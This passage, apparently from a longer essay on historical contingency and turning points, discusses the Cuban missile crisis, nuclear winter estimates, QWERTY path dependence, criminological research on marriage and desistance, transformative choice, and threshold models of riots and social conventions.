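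Small causes decided some outcomes in 1945. On 9 August, the crew carrying the second atomic bomb found their first target, the city of Kokura, hidden by cloud and smoke, and flew on to Nagasaki. The weather was decisive for the people of both cities, but it probably made little difference to the end of the war, and less to the long-run future of humanity.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a much better candidate for a branching point. After American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, President Kennedy and his advisers considered an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade. Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings, and on the first day's tapes he leans towards an air strike, though he later chose the blockade. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret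 one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

An air strike is an almost ideal counterfactual because the president considered it, the military chiefs recommended it, and its consequences would have followed within days. An invasion would probably have come next, and it would have met more than 40,000 Soviet troops with about 100 tactical nuclear warheads. Washington did not know the warheads were there.

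The leaders nearly lost control of the decision because of accidents. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane without Moscow's permission. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week to answer such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible, but Kennedy held back. That same day another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigation error, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it.

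The most famous story from that day concerns the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. American destroyers were dropping small explosive charges to make it surface. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, had no contact with Moscow, believed war might have begun, and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. In the popular version, the senior officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to consent and saved the world.

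The evidence for this story is weaker than its fame suggests. Orlov's account appeared some forty years after the crisis, and other veterans of the flotilla questioned it. It isn't clear whether Arkhipov persuaded the captain or the captain calmed down by himself. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov described a dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American planes flew low over it with searchlights on and guns firing. In *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Svetlana Savranskaya (2005) compared the veterans' recollections and found that they also conflict about the rules for using the torpedo.

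A launch from B-59 would have led to general nuclear war only if Kennedy had retaliated, Khrushchev had responded, and neither had found a way to stop. If each step had a one-half chance, the risk of general war after a launch would have been one in eight, which is still an appalling risk for one tired man to create. The case for sensitivity doesn't depend on B-59, because the evidence about the U-2s and the undiscovered warheads is much firmer.

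### How many people a nuclear war would have affected

Whether the crisis was a branching point for the whole species depends partly on how many people a war would have killed. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans, recalled that the military's estimates in 1961 implied about 600 million deaths from an American first strike, roughly a fifth of the world's population. Those estimates left out the effects of fire and smoke.

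Later research suggests that smoke from a nuclear war could kill more people than the weapons do directly. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) modelled a war between the United States and Russia with 4,400 weapons. In their model, about 360 million people die directly. Burning cities put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, harvests fail in the cold, and more than 5 billion people starve within about two years. The model assumes that trade in food stops.

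The amount of soot is uncertain. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. The larger estimate also assumes modern arsenals, whereas in 1962 the United States had more than 25,000 warheads and the Soviet Union a little over 3,000. Still, a war between the two countries could have starved people on every continent, which no earlier quarrel between two governments could have done. Such a war meets the test of scope much more clearly than anything that happened at Cahokia or Mesa Verde.

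It is less certain that the effects would have lasted. They would have if a war had killed everyone. But if a billion people had survived, they might have rebuilt something like the old world within a few centuries, or they might have built something very different, and no historical case can show which.

The peaceful outcome was not permanent either, because settling the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 could not prevent a war in 1983 or 2030. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since the crisis, the chance of at least one war between 1962 and 2026 would have been about 47 per cent. A civilisation can go from peace to nuclear war at any time, but it cannot then return to the peace it had before. People have to keep making the right choice to preserve peace, so each crisis is important, but no single one can secure peace permanently.

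### What a keyboard can prove

For forty years, economists have used the standard English keyboard layout to argue about how to show that an early accident had lasting effects. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David argued that the layout is a case of path dependence, in which later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. Typists learned the layout most offices had, and offices bought the machines most typists could use, so a modest early lead became a standard. David added that the layout was inferior. August Dvorak had patented a supposedly faster one in 1936, and US Navy tests in the 1940s suggested that retraining typists would pay for itself within about ten days of work.

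Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the navy's tests had serious flaws and that Dvorak had been the navy's leading expert on such studies. In a government experiment in 1956, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days to regain their old speed, and then improved less with further practice than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. QWERTY had also competed with many rival keyboards in the 1880s and 1890s. If Dvorak's layout was hardly better than QWERTY, its failure does not need a historical explanation.

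This is a strong answer to the claim that the world is stuck with a bad keyboard, but a weaker one to the claim that history determined which keyboard people use. David later insisted that path dependence does not require an inefficient result. France mostly uses the AZERTY layout and Germany mostly uses QWERTZ, and both have lasted for generations alongside QWERTY. If the best layout always won regardless of its history, these small differences would be hard to explain.

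The choice of which side of the road to drive on is a clearer example. Capoccia and Kelemen quote the economist Brian Arthur, who imagined an island where the first drivers pick a side at random. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone else joins it. But they object that in Europe someone with power often made the decision. Paris made a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests carried the French standard to much of the continent. Each country's side depended less on chance events among early drivers than on which army arrived. Some countries still drive on the left and others on the right, so both alternatives were possible and could last.

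Even this result could be reversed with considerable effort. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in September 1967, after years of planning and although voters had rejected the change in a 1955 referendum. The government could coordinate the switch, which no driver could have made safely alone.

The keyboard dispute shows that it is harder than it first appears to prove an arrangement has trapped people. One that has lasted a hundred years may have done so, or it may simply be good enough that nobody wants to pay for a change. Telling these apart requires knowing what the alternative was worth and what switching would have cost. Persistence is also easiest to demonstrate when little is at stake, because people often try to escape from arrangements that make them miserable. A harmful arrangement can still last if its victims can't act together, or if the people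 who benefit are strong enough to stop them, as some writers fear would happen with advanced AI.

### Inventions and their uses

In all these cases, the arrival of a technology was easier to predict than how people used it. Several countries were making machines in the eighteenth century, and several investigated a nuclear bomb in the twentieth. When people with little contact approach the same invention at about the same time, removing one of them probably only delays the invention. But the records of October 1962 show well-informed people with the same weapons and the same photographs recommending opposite courses of action.

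The spread of nuclear weapons was also less inevitable than their invention. In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them in 2026. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, although its scientists still knew how to make them. Treaties, alliances and domestic politics dissuaded many governments that had the knowledge and money to build nuclear weapons.

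The distinction has limits. A technology's use can be nearly inevitable too, if competitors will ruin anyone who doesn't adopt it, as cheap machine-spun yarn ruined many people who spun by hand. And even when an invention is bound to arrive, its use may depend greatly on which country gets it first. If Germany had built an atomic bomb in 1944, a rival's one-year delay in building its own would have mattered far more than the eventual spread of the knowledge.

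## What studies of individual lives show about turning points

Sociologists who study the life course can test claims about turning points in a way that historians of a single episode, such as the Cuban missile crisis, cannot. Millions of people marry, change jobs or join an army every year. Many similar people don't, and their lives give some idea of what would have happened otherwise.

### Directions and changes of direction

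*Trajectories and turning points over the life course* (Gotlib and Wheaton, 1997) defines a trajectory as the continuation of a direction, and a turning point as a disruption that changes the direction. The two ideas depend on each other, because nobody can recognise a new direction without knowing the old one. A turning point doesn't have to be dramatic, or even a single event.

A transition is a change of role that society expects at some stage of life, such as leaving school for a job. Legewie and Tucci (2019), in *Conceptualizing Turning Points in Socio-economic Trajectories*, contrast it with dropping out of school without a qualification, which is not part of the standard biography and may or may not change the direction of a person's life. Many transitions don't change that direction. A doctor's daughter who enters medical school takes on a new role but continues on the path everyone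 expected.

The same transition can also help one person and harm another. The sociologist Glen Elder followed people who had grown up in Oakland, California, during the Great Depression. Reimer reports in *Subjective and Objective Dimensions of Turning Points* that disadvantaged young men who joined the military early later did better than others on Elder's measures of success. Men who joined after the age of thirty did worse, because service interrupted lives already under way.

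In a 1997 article, the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that a turning point is a fairly short change between two longer stretches that differ in direction or character. Suppose a woman loses a job she has held for ten years. The loss was an interruption if she finds a similar job after three months, but a turning point if she spends the next eight years in and out of work. Two months after the dismissal, nobody can know which it will be. A turning point can be identified only after the second stretch has run for a while (the philosopher Arthur Danto had made a related point about how historians describe events), so anyone who says that one is happening now is making a forecast.

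O'Carroll and Gray (2010), in *A Life History and Mixed Methods approach to examining Turning Points*, list the four kinds of turning point Abbott described. In the first three, a person moves from one stable trajectory to another, from drifting to stability, or from stability to drifting. In the fourth, the outcome depends on the order in which things happen during the change. Only the fourth comes close to a branching point, since the others describe what came before and after without implying that anything else could have happened.

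### What people report and what records show

Researchers can find turning points by asking people what changed their lives. Elder and two colleagues asked participants in a study of military service to list five turning points each, and many named education, marriage and war. Researchers can also look for a change of direction in something measurable, such as income. Abbott suggested looking for the highest and lowest points of a curve.

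Legewie and Tucci find faults in both methods. If people decide for themselves what counts as a turning point, two of them may use the term for quite different things, and an outsider may think some of those things trivial. A curve can also mislead. An ice-cream seller's income peaks every summer without any change of direction in the seller's life. A nurse who becomes a carpenter on the same pay has changed direction, but the income curve doesn't show it.

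The two methods agree only in part. Reimer quotes the sociologist John Clausen, who found that most of the turning points people named were predictable transitions. These people had come to see themselves differently, but their lives had not necessarily changed course. Grossetti (2006), in *L’imprévisibilité dans les parcours sociaux*, warns that people who tell their life stories tend to exaggerate either the logic of events ("I had always wanted to do that") or the part that luck played. Asking about turning points can also influence the answers, so Legewie and Tucci did not mention them when they asked people in Germany to tell their life stories.

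One proposal is to combine the methods, so that a turning point would have to change someone's social position, matter to that person, and spill over from one part of life into others. This is sensible, but fewer events would count as turning points, and most earlier studies measured only one or two of these three things.

### Boys from Boston, followed to the age of 70

The most influential research on turning points began in 1940, when Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck of Harvard Law School started studying 500 delinquent boys in Boston, aged 10 to 17. They matched each one with a non-delinquent boy of the same age, ethnic background and IQ who also lived in a poor district. The Gluecks gathered data on both groups at about ages 14, 25 and 32, and also interviewed their teachers, neighbours and employers.

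Decades later the criminologists Robert Sampson and John Laub reconstructed these files and traced the delinquent group through criminal and death records. They describe the results in *A Life-Course View of the Development of Crime* (Sampson and Laub, 2005). They also interviewed 52 of the men, then in their sixties or about 70. They chose some who had stopped offending, some who had persisted and some who had gone back and forth.

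Childhood was a poor guide to when a man would stop offending. Sampson and Laub identified the boys whose early temperament and behaviour seemed to put them most at risk of a long criminal career. On average, these men committed their last recorded offence at 38.7, compared with 37.4 for the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain. Ages varied widely within both groups, so when a boy would stop offending was still largely unsettled at 14.

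The men named marriage, military service, reform school, work and moving house as turning points. Sampson and Laub suggest that such changes cut a man off from his past, allow someone to supervise him, change his daily routine and let him see himself as a different kind of person. Their statistics also linked marriage, military service and steady work to less crime, so the men's accounts roughly agreed with the records.

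Sampson, Laub and Wimer (2006) estimated the effect of marriage on crime in *Does Marriage Reduce Crime?* They first calculated how likely each man was to be married in each year, given his childhood and everything the records showed about his life up to then. They then gave more weight to years in which his marital status was less expected. If a man had an 80 per cent chance of being married and was, that year counted 1.25 times (1/0.8). If he had a 20 per cent chance and was married, it counted five times. This was meant to make the married and unmarried years comparable, as if a coin toss had decided who married.

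Sampson and his co-authors found about 35 per cent less crime in married years, both for 475 men up to the age of 32 and for the 52 men up to 70. Sampson and Laub describe this as a fall in the probability of crime, but the abstract of the 2006 article gives it as a fall in the odds. If a man had a 40 per cent chance of offending in an unmarried year, his chance in a married year would be 26 per cent if the probability fell by 35 per cent, and about 30 per cent if the odds did.

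The weighting works only if the records contain everything that affects both marriage and crime. Sampson and Laub had dozens of measures, and they argue that a missing factor would need an implausibly large influence to overturn the result. But the records don't show when a man decides he has had enough of prison, and that decision could affect both whether he marries and whether he commits crimes.

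They also reinterpreted the result, seeing marriage "not as a singular turning point" but as an influence that can vary from year to year, because people marry, divorce and remarry. In the bifurcation equation, this resembles a steady push more than a ridge between two valleys. If the push ends with the marriage, the effect may end too, and an average over married and unmarried years can't show how much would remain.

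Offending fell with age in every group that Sampson and Laub examined, which is another reason to doubt that the wedding was a branching point. Marriage may often have affected when a man stopped offending rather than whether he did. The timing still matters a great deal in a single life, because a man who stops at 25 instead of 45 spares other people twenty years of crime.

### Whether the change came before the wedding

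The review *On the measurement and identification of turning points in criminology* treats marriage and employment as part of the process of leaving crime, and therefore as very hard to isolate as causes. For example, a man who has already begun to drink less and turn up for work is more likely to find someone willing to marry him.

Lyngstad and Skarðhamar (2013), in *Understanding the Marriage Effect*, used Norwegian registers to examine the timing. They compared offending in the years around the wedding for all 120,821 men who first married between 1995 and 2001 at ages 20 to 50. The table converts their estimates into odds, with the year of the wedding set at 1.

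| Year | Any offence | Serious crime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years before | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| 3 years before | 1.39 | 1.21 |
| 1 year before | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| Wedding | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year after | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 3 years after | 1.07 | 1.27 |
| 5 years after | 1.12 | 1.26 |

Nearly all the fall in offending came before the wedding, and for serious crime more than half of that fall had been reversed five years later. Lyngstad and Skarðhamar suggest that men with a tendency to offend marry during unusually calm periods, which don't always last. The study has no comparison group of men who stayed single. It also adjusts for a man's age at his wedding rather than his age in each year, so ordinary ageing may explain part of the earlier fall, though not the later rise.

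American records show a similar pattern. Massenkoff and Rose (2022), in *Family Formation and Crime*, linked arrests in Washington State to birth and marriage certificates. Arrests of both men and women fell by about half in the three years before marriage and then stayed level. (The marriage data cover only couples who had a child together at some point.)

Arrests changed more suddenly around pregnancy than around marriage. Women's arrests dropped steeply in the first months of a first pregnancy and settled at about half their earlier level. Men's fell by about 20 per cent, mostly six or seven months before the birth, when many would have just learned of the pregnancy. Massenkoff and Rose compared these parents with people who had their first child a few years later in life, and separately with parents whose babies were stillborn, and reached the same conclusion both ways. Because records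 of this kind can reveal a sudden change, the smooth slope before marriage is stronger evidence that the change there was gradual.

Even this change was not an improvement in every respect. Monthly arrests of new fathers for domestic violence rose from under 10 per 10,000 men before the pregnancy to about 15 per 10,000 just after the birth. A researcher who counted only drug offences would see only an improvement.

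The review *Does marriage reduce crime?* covers 58 studies. Most of them found less crime among married people, but none established that marriage was the cause. Only a few checked whether the marriage or the drop in offending came first, and some of those found that offending had fallen before the marriage.

Defenders of the marriage effect can reasonably reply that if a relationship reduces crime, the reduction should start before the wedding. A researcher who treats all earlier change as a sign of who was going to marry anyway would then miss part of the effect. In 1998 Laub, Sampson and the criminologist Daniel Nagin had already described the bond between partners as an investment that grows gradually from courtship onwards, and two of the Boston men said their turning point was meeting their wives. Living together before marriage was also much more common in Norway in the 1990s than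 in Boston in the 1950s. In the 1998 analysis, the clear fall in crime came after the wedding.

This reply preserves the idea that relationships change people, but it no longer ties the change to a date. The change is slow and has no obvious moment at which it could have gone the other way, except perhaps the couple's first meeting. A chance meeting would be a good example of a small cause, but registers record only weddings, not how couples met.

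The choice of partner also matters. In *Effect of Marriage and Spousal Criminality on Recidivism*, Andersen, Andersen and Skov used records of 102,839 men to compare previously convicted Danish men who married with similar men who didn't. Marriage reduced reoffending only if the wife had no criminal record. They matched the men on recorded characteristics, so unrecorded differences could again have affected the result, but it makes it harder to assume that marriage has a single effect.

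### Unpredictable and lasting

Grossetti says a bifurcation occurs in a life when what happens during a short period is at least partly unpredictable and has consequences that outlast that period. He had earlier distinguished two metaphors for bifurcation, the road junction and the change of state.

Lasting consequences and an uncertain outcome can each occur without the other. Retirement has lasting consequences but is usually expected. When a couple nearly separates but stays together, the outcome may have been uncertain, but little changes. Daily routine has neither property. Habits that form gradually can be predictable at every step and still become very hard to escape, as some addictions do.

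Grossetti also sorts unpredictable situations by whether people can foresee the moment and the possible outcomes:

| | Foreseeable moment | Unforeseeable moment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreseeable outcomes | Crossroads, such as a competitive examination | Anticipated risk, such as illness or unemployment |
| Unforeseeable outcomes | Planned change of state, such as retirement | Crisis |

A crisis often develops when trouble spreads between parts of life that are normally separate. If a husband and wife run a business together, for instance, both may lose their jobs if they divorce. One type of situation can also turn into another. A pupil who fails at a crossroads may leave school, quarrel with the family and end up in a crisis. A crisis may also narrow over time to two or three clear options.

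Institutions partly determine how lasting a choice is. Grossetti explains that French schools sort pupils at fixed points, and that those who miss a selective track find it hard to return. In Quebec, young people often leave education to work or travel and go back later. A poor decision at 16 may therefore be a bifurcation in France but only a delay in Quebec. He adds that no consequence is completely irreversible, although undoing one never quite restores the starting point.

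The definition is useful because it separates surprise from permanence, but it is looser than the definition of a branching point. Unpredictability depends on who is predicting, so a cardiologist may expect a heart attack that surprises the patient. The definition also does not require a small cause, since a factory closure that ends a thousand careers can be both unforeseen and lasting. Grossetti applies it here to individual lives and leaves larger levels of action for separate study.

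### Choices that change the chooser

A person facing a major life choice may know all the options and still be unable to compare them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone who has a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say it is wonderful, but that no human can understand what it is like.

The usual way to make a decision is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Paul argues that this method fails for some experiences. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it, as tasting durian for the first time does. It is personally transformative if it changes what they care about most. When an experience is both, people can't fully assess the outcome beforehand, and the experience may change the values they would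 use to assess it. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

One objection is that people can consult those who have gone before. Paul replies that averages don't reveal what an experience will be like for a particular person, and that someone who decides purely by statistics gives up trying to choose from their own point of view. Also, new vampires judge by a vampire's values, so their contentment doesn't show that a human would have been right to join them.

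The philosopher Richard Pettigrew answers that uncertainty about values can go into the calculation like any other uncertainty. Suppose a woman gives childlessness a value of 3, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she would value parenthood at 10 and a 40 per cent chance that she would value it at −5. Parenthood then has an expected value of 4, slightly higher than childlessness. This seems a fair answer to the problem of ignorance, provided that she can put rough numbers on her doubts. But it doesn't settle whether her present values or her future ones should count. If she now prizes her freedom and would later prize her child more, she may prefer childlessness now and parenthood once she is a parent, and the calculation needs a rule for weighing those preferences. Paul suggests that people ask instead whether they want to discover who they will become.

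The arrest records offer a little indirect support for the idea that parenthood changes people. Massenkoff and Rose found large, permanent falls in arrests after a first child but only brief ones around a second, although a second baby also takes up time and money. They think a lasting change in preferences may be the reason. However, arrests are a crude measure of what people value, and most parents in the study were never arrested.

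A transformative experience need not be a branching point. Growing up changes what nearly everyone cares about, but children have no alternative to it. Where there is a real choice, Paul explains why it may be hard to say which branch is better, even for someone who can see both.

### What makes these findings possible

Researchers can learn this much about lives because of four conditions:

- There are many comparable lives. The Gluecks could match delinquent boys with others from equally poor districts, and Massenkoff and Rose could use people who became parents later as a guide to what would have happened without a child.
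- Lives have expected stages. Most people leave school, start work and retire within a fairly narrow range of ages, so researchers know what an ordinary course looks like and can line up thousands of people by the number of years before or after a wedding.
- Someone outside the life can observe it. Teachers and employers can contradict a man's own account, and a researcher can still read his police file after he has died.
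- Researchers can measure the same thing repeatedly. Without the five years before the wedding, the Norwegian men would have seemed to show only that offending rises slightly after marriage.

Even so, Mayer (2009), in *New Directions in Life Course Research*, found relatively few studies that connected childhood with late life, and most of those reported weak lasting effects or none. Exceptions included health and the tendency of divorce to run in families. He also wants researchers to compare people born in many different years. The Boston men were all born between 1924 and 1932 and came of age around the Second World War, when the army and the factories took in young men with criminal records and little schooling. A boy with the same record born fifty years later would have had fewer such chances to change direction.

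## Whether turning points scale from persons to populations

A turning point in one life rarely shows up in a country's statistics. Suppose each of 100 people faces a decision that is equally likely to raise or lower their yearly income by £10,000. The average income of the group will typically change by about £1,000. In a group of a million it will typically change by only £10, because the gains and losses nearly cancel. The typical change is £10,000 divided by the square root of the number of people, so it shrinks as the population grows.

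This is why Maxwell, in *Determinism and Free Will* (the 1873 essay on singular points), thought it possible to predict people "considered in crowds, after the statistical method". Grossetti (2016), in *L'imprévisibilité dans le monde social*, similarly observes that in modern statistics the yearly numbers of graduates, unemployed people and divorces usually change slowly unless a war, serious unrest or a new law intervenes, even though many of the divorced couples did not expect to separate.

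Personal turning points cancel out across a population only if each person has about the same influence on the total. If one person's choice makes up a tenth of the total, the total remains uncertain however many other people there are. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, other Americans' decisions that week did not offset Kennedy's choice between a blockade and an air strike.

People also have to decide independently. A war can push a million lives in the same direction, but it is a large cause. A small cause can move a whole population of ordinary people only if they influence one another. Coupling is the degree to which one person's choice depends on the choices of others.

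### A crowd on the edge of a riot

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with threshold 1 to join in. Those two lead the person with threshold 2 to join, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

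If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks the window but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and this one as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. The two crowds are almost identical, so it is risky to infer what people want from what a crowd does.

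He also gives a general rule. If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Suppose each person in a crowd of 100 joins a riot once a certain number of others, their threshold, are rioting. The riot stops growing when the number of people willing to riot at its current size equals the number already rioting. If the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12, about four people riot. If the standard deviation is 13, nearly everyone does. The average person is equally reluctant in both crowds, but the second has a few more people ready to start.

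Granovetter's altered crowd could also riot in full, because 100 rioters would keep one another going. It stays calm only because nobody is willing to be the second rioter. If a bystander threw a stone by mistake, there would be two rioters, and the rest would follow.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave people an average chance of about 3 per cent of acting against their thresholds by mistake. They simulated crowds of 100 with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, the value at which Granovetter had found the outcome most sensitive to small changes. Without mistakes, almost everyone rioted in about a quarter of the crowds, and riots failed to spread in the rest. With mistakes, every crowd ended up rioting within about 25 rounds. Crowds of 1,000 took only about 10 rounds. The outcome remained hard to predict only in crowds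 of 10.

Granovetter's rule explains why. In a large crowd, mistakes have the same effect as widening the spread of thresholds, here from a standard deviation of 12.2 to about 15. At that value the calm outcome no longer exists, so the first stone determines only when the riot starts, like Maxwell's spark in the dry forest.

A large crowd can still have two possible outcomes. If the average threshold is 40 and people make the same mistakes, either almost everyone stays calm or almost everyone riots. But about a third of the crowd would have to start rioting before the rest followed, which is more than 300,000 people in a crowd of a million. As the crowd grows, both outcomes can remain possible, but no ordinary member can tip it from one to the other alone.

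All this assumes that everyone can see the whole square. If people watch only their friends, a riot can stall in one corner because the next person who would have joined can't see enough rioters. Large populations may therefore be more fragile or more divided than Macy and Evtushenko's results suggest.

### Two outcomes without a jump in anyone

Granovetter gave everyone a sharp threshold, so the jump in the crowd might simply come from the jumps in its members. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, used a smoother rule. Each person chooses between two options, +1 and −1, and gains by agreeing with other people. J is the strength of that gain, and β is larger when private tastes vary less. The average choice is m, so m = 0 means an even split and m = 1 means everyone chose +1.

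When neither option has an advantage of its own, the chance that a person chooses +1 is

1/(1 + e^(−2βJm))

This chance rises smoothly with m. Subtracting the chance of −1 from it gives that person's expected choice, which is tanh(βJm). The population is at rest when the average choice equals the expected one:

m = tanh(βJm)

If βJ is 0.5, an accidental lean of 0.1 towards +1 shrinks to 0.05 in the next round and soon vanishes. If βJ is 1.5, the same lean grows to 0.15, 0.22 and 0.32 over the next three rounds and settles near 0.86, where about 93 per cent of people choose +1. A lean the other way settles near −0.86. A population can therefore have a fork even though nobody in it has one. The fork appears at βJ = 1, and βJ − 1 corresponds to r in the basic bifurcation equation. The model of discontent among the Pueblo farmers has the same form.

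Once a population has settled on +1, one can also calculate how many people would have to insist on −1, whatever the others did, to overturn that choice:

| βJ | Stable values of m | Share choosing the majority option | Committed minority needed to overturn it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | No majority | No settled choice to overturn |
| 1.5 | ±0.86 | 93% | About 9% |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 98% | About 16% |
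| 3 | ±0.995 | 99.7% | About 24% |

Coupling between individuals makes a population easy to shift before it has settled and hard to shift afterwards. Whether a small cause could decide the outcome therefore depends partly on whether the population has settled.

The size of the population also affects which small causes matter. If 100 people begin by tossing coins, their average will typically lean one way by about 0.1. For 8 billion people, the typical lean is only about 0.00001. Feedback can amplify either lean. If everyone slightly prefers +1, so that 50.05 per cent would choose it without influence from others, the preference adds a lean of 0.001. That is much smaller than the typical chance lean among 100 people, but about 90 times larger than the typical chance lean among 8 billion.

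In a very large population, a slight preference that nearly everyone shares will almost always outweigh random differences in individual choices. A small cause can still decide the outcome, but only if it acts on many people at once, as the default setting of a popular program does.

### Songs and names

Because nobody can rerun a society, some experimenters have run several small ones side by side. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided these visitors into eight "worlds", where every song started with zero downloads and people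 saw only the downloads from their own world.

The worlds contained the same songs and similar people, but they produced different hits. A song's share of the downloads varied more between these worlds than between groups of people who had chosen independently. In all eight worlds, the popular songs were also further ahead of the rest than they were among the independent listeners. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where the site listed the songs by popularity. The songs that the independent listeners liked best never did very badly, and the ones they liked least never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

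This is unusually direct evidence that a group had alternatives and that early accidents helped determine which one occurred. Salganik and colleagues add that each world's hits would look predictable in retrospect, because the listeners there seem to agree about what is good. A historian who knew only one world could easily find reasons to think its most popular song was bound to succeed.

The result was weaker when Salganik and Watts tested whether a false start would last. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a similar market with 12,207 participants, in which they inverted the true popularity ranking. Most songs then gained or lost real popularity in line with the false figures. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the early ranking did not fully determine which songs succeeded.

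In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues studied how people overturn an existing convention. They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round they paired the members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Pairs earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then brought in confederates who kept typing a different one.

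In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the members, and on average 6 per cent of the others were using the new name at the end. In the other five, the confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and at least 72 per cent of the others switched. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

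However, one person was about 3 to 5 per cent of a group that small. When Centola and colleagues simulated populations of up to 100,000, the share needed hardly changed with size, and in large populations it came close to 24.3 per cent. That would be about 1.9 billion of 8 billion people. One more person could in principle complete such a minority, but assembling the rest would be an enormous task.

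Centola and colleagues emphasise that the figure of 25 per cent isn't universal. Other models had suggested 10 per cent, and research on women in corporate leadership 30 or even 40. Their own model gives a smaller figure if people remember fewer past meetings.

Tipping can also be predictable. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* reports a large laboratory study in which people's preferences slowly turned against an existing norm, but breaking it alone remained costly. In 96 per cent of cases, a threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon a harmful norm. If researchers can predict the outcome from the costs and benefits, accidents can't have had much influence on it, however suddenly the group changed.

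It is hard to know how far any of this applies to serious matters. Nobody in these experiments had a religion, a career or a family at stake, and the groups existed only briefly. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have critics and advertisers. Centola and colleagues note that people outside the laboratory may be emotionally attached to a custom, although their model suggests that a slightly larger minority could still overturn it.

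The results probably apply best to things like technical standards, where people gain mainly by agreeing and don't much mind which option wins. They apply less well to conflicts where one side loses if the other gets its way, and they hardly apply when a few people can decide for everyone.

### From small scales to large ones

Grossetti measures social phenomena by how many people they involve, how long they last and how many areas of life they touch. A televised match involves millions of people for two hours, while a family line may involve a few dozen people for centuries. Grossetti counts a surprise as a bifurcation only if its effects reach a larger scale on at least one of these measures. An illness that ends a person's career and marriage qualifies, although it changes nothing for the country.

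Most surprises in individual lives don't change larger social patterns. A few workers' children become engineers, but school results still generally follow social class. Large changes can come from many ordinary decisions, as when drivers who all choose the same road cause a traffic jam. The last car to arrive contributes no more to the jam than the others. If a crash blocks the road, however, one event has far more effect than any other. Grossetti uses "bifurcation" only for cases where some small events matter much more than others and the larger structure is unstable.

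The American electricity industry may be such a case. Grossetti draws on research by Granovetter and Patrick McGuire, who argue that three systems were feasible around the end of the nineteenth century: public ownership, small local producers, and large private companies. Thomas Edison and his associates used their business and political connections to establish the large private companies, which then dominated for about a century.

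This is good evidence that decisions by a small circle can shape a whole industry for several generations. But the people in Edison's circle had far more money and influence than most. They also settled the matter for only one country. France, for example, nationalised most of its electricity industry in 1946.

According to *Bifurcation*, an entry in the online geography encyclopedia Hypergeo, bifurcations are frequent for individuals and local places but rather rare at larger scales. Its large-scale examples include political revolutions and the discovery or exhaustion of a resource. Averaging would also lead one to expect fewer bifurcations at larger scales, but the entry gives no counts, and the comparison depends on whether one counts the total or the rate per person or country. Suppose every person has one bifurcation in 70 years and every country has one in 10. The world's 8 billion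 people would then have more than 100 million a year and its 200 or so countries only 20, but a country would be seven times as likely as a person to have one in any given year.

Stories about small causes of great events are also weaker evidence than they seem. On 9 November 1989, an East German official's improvised answer at a press conference suggested that people could cross the border immediately. Crowds gathered, and the Berlin Wall opened that night. Some writers treat this as a case of chaos, in which arbitrarily small differences grow very fast. In *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, the philosopher Lohse (2025) replies that a suggestive story can't establish chaos. Researchers would need a mathematical model, and would first have to decide whether it should cover East Germany, both Germanies or the whole Cold War.

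A system can have a branching point without being chaotic in this sense, as a ball balanced on a ridge does. But calling the official's answer a branching point requires evidence that a different answer would have led to a different lasting result. The government had already planned to relax its travel rules from the next day, and hundreds of thousands of people had been demonstrating that autumn. The answer may have changed when and how the Wall opened more than it changed the Wall's fate.

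### What a more connected world changes

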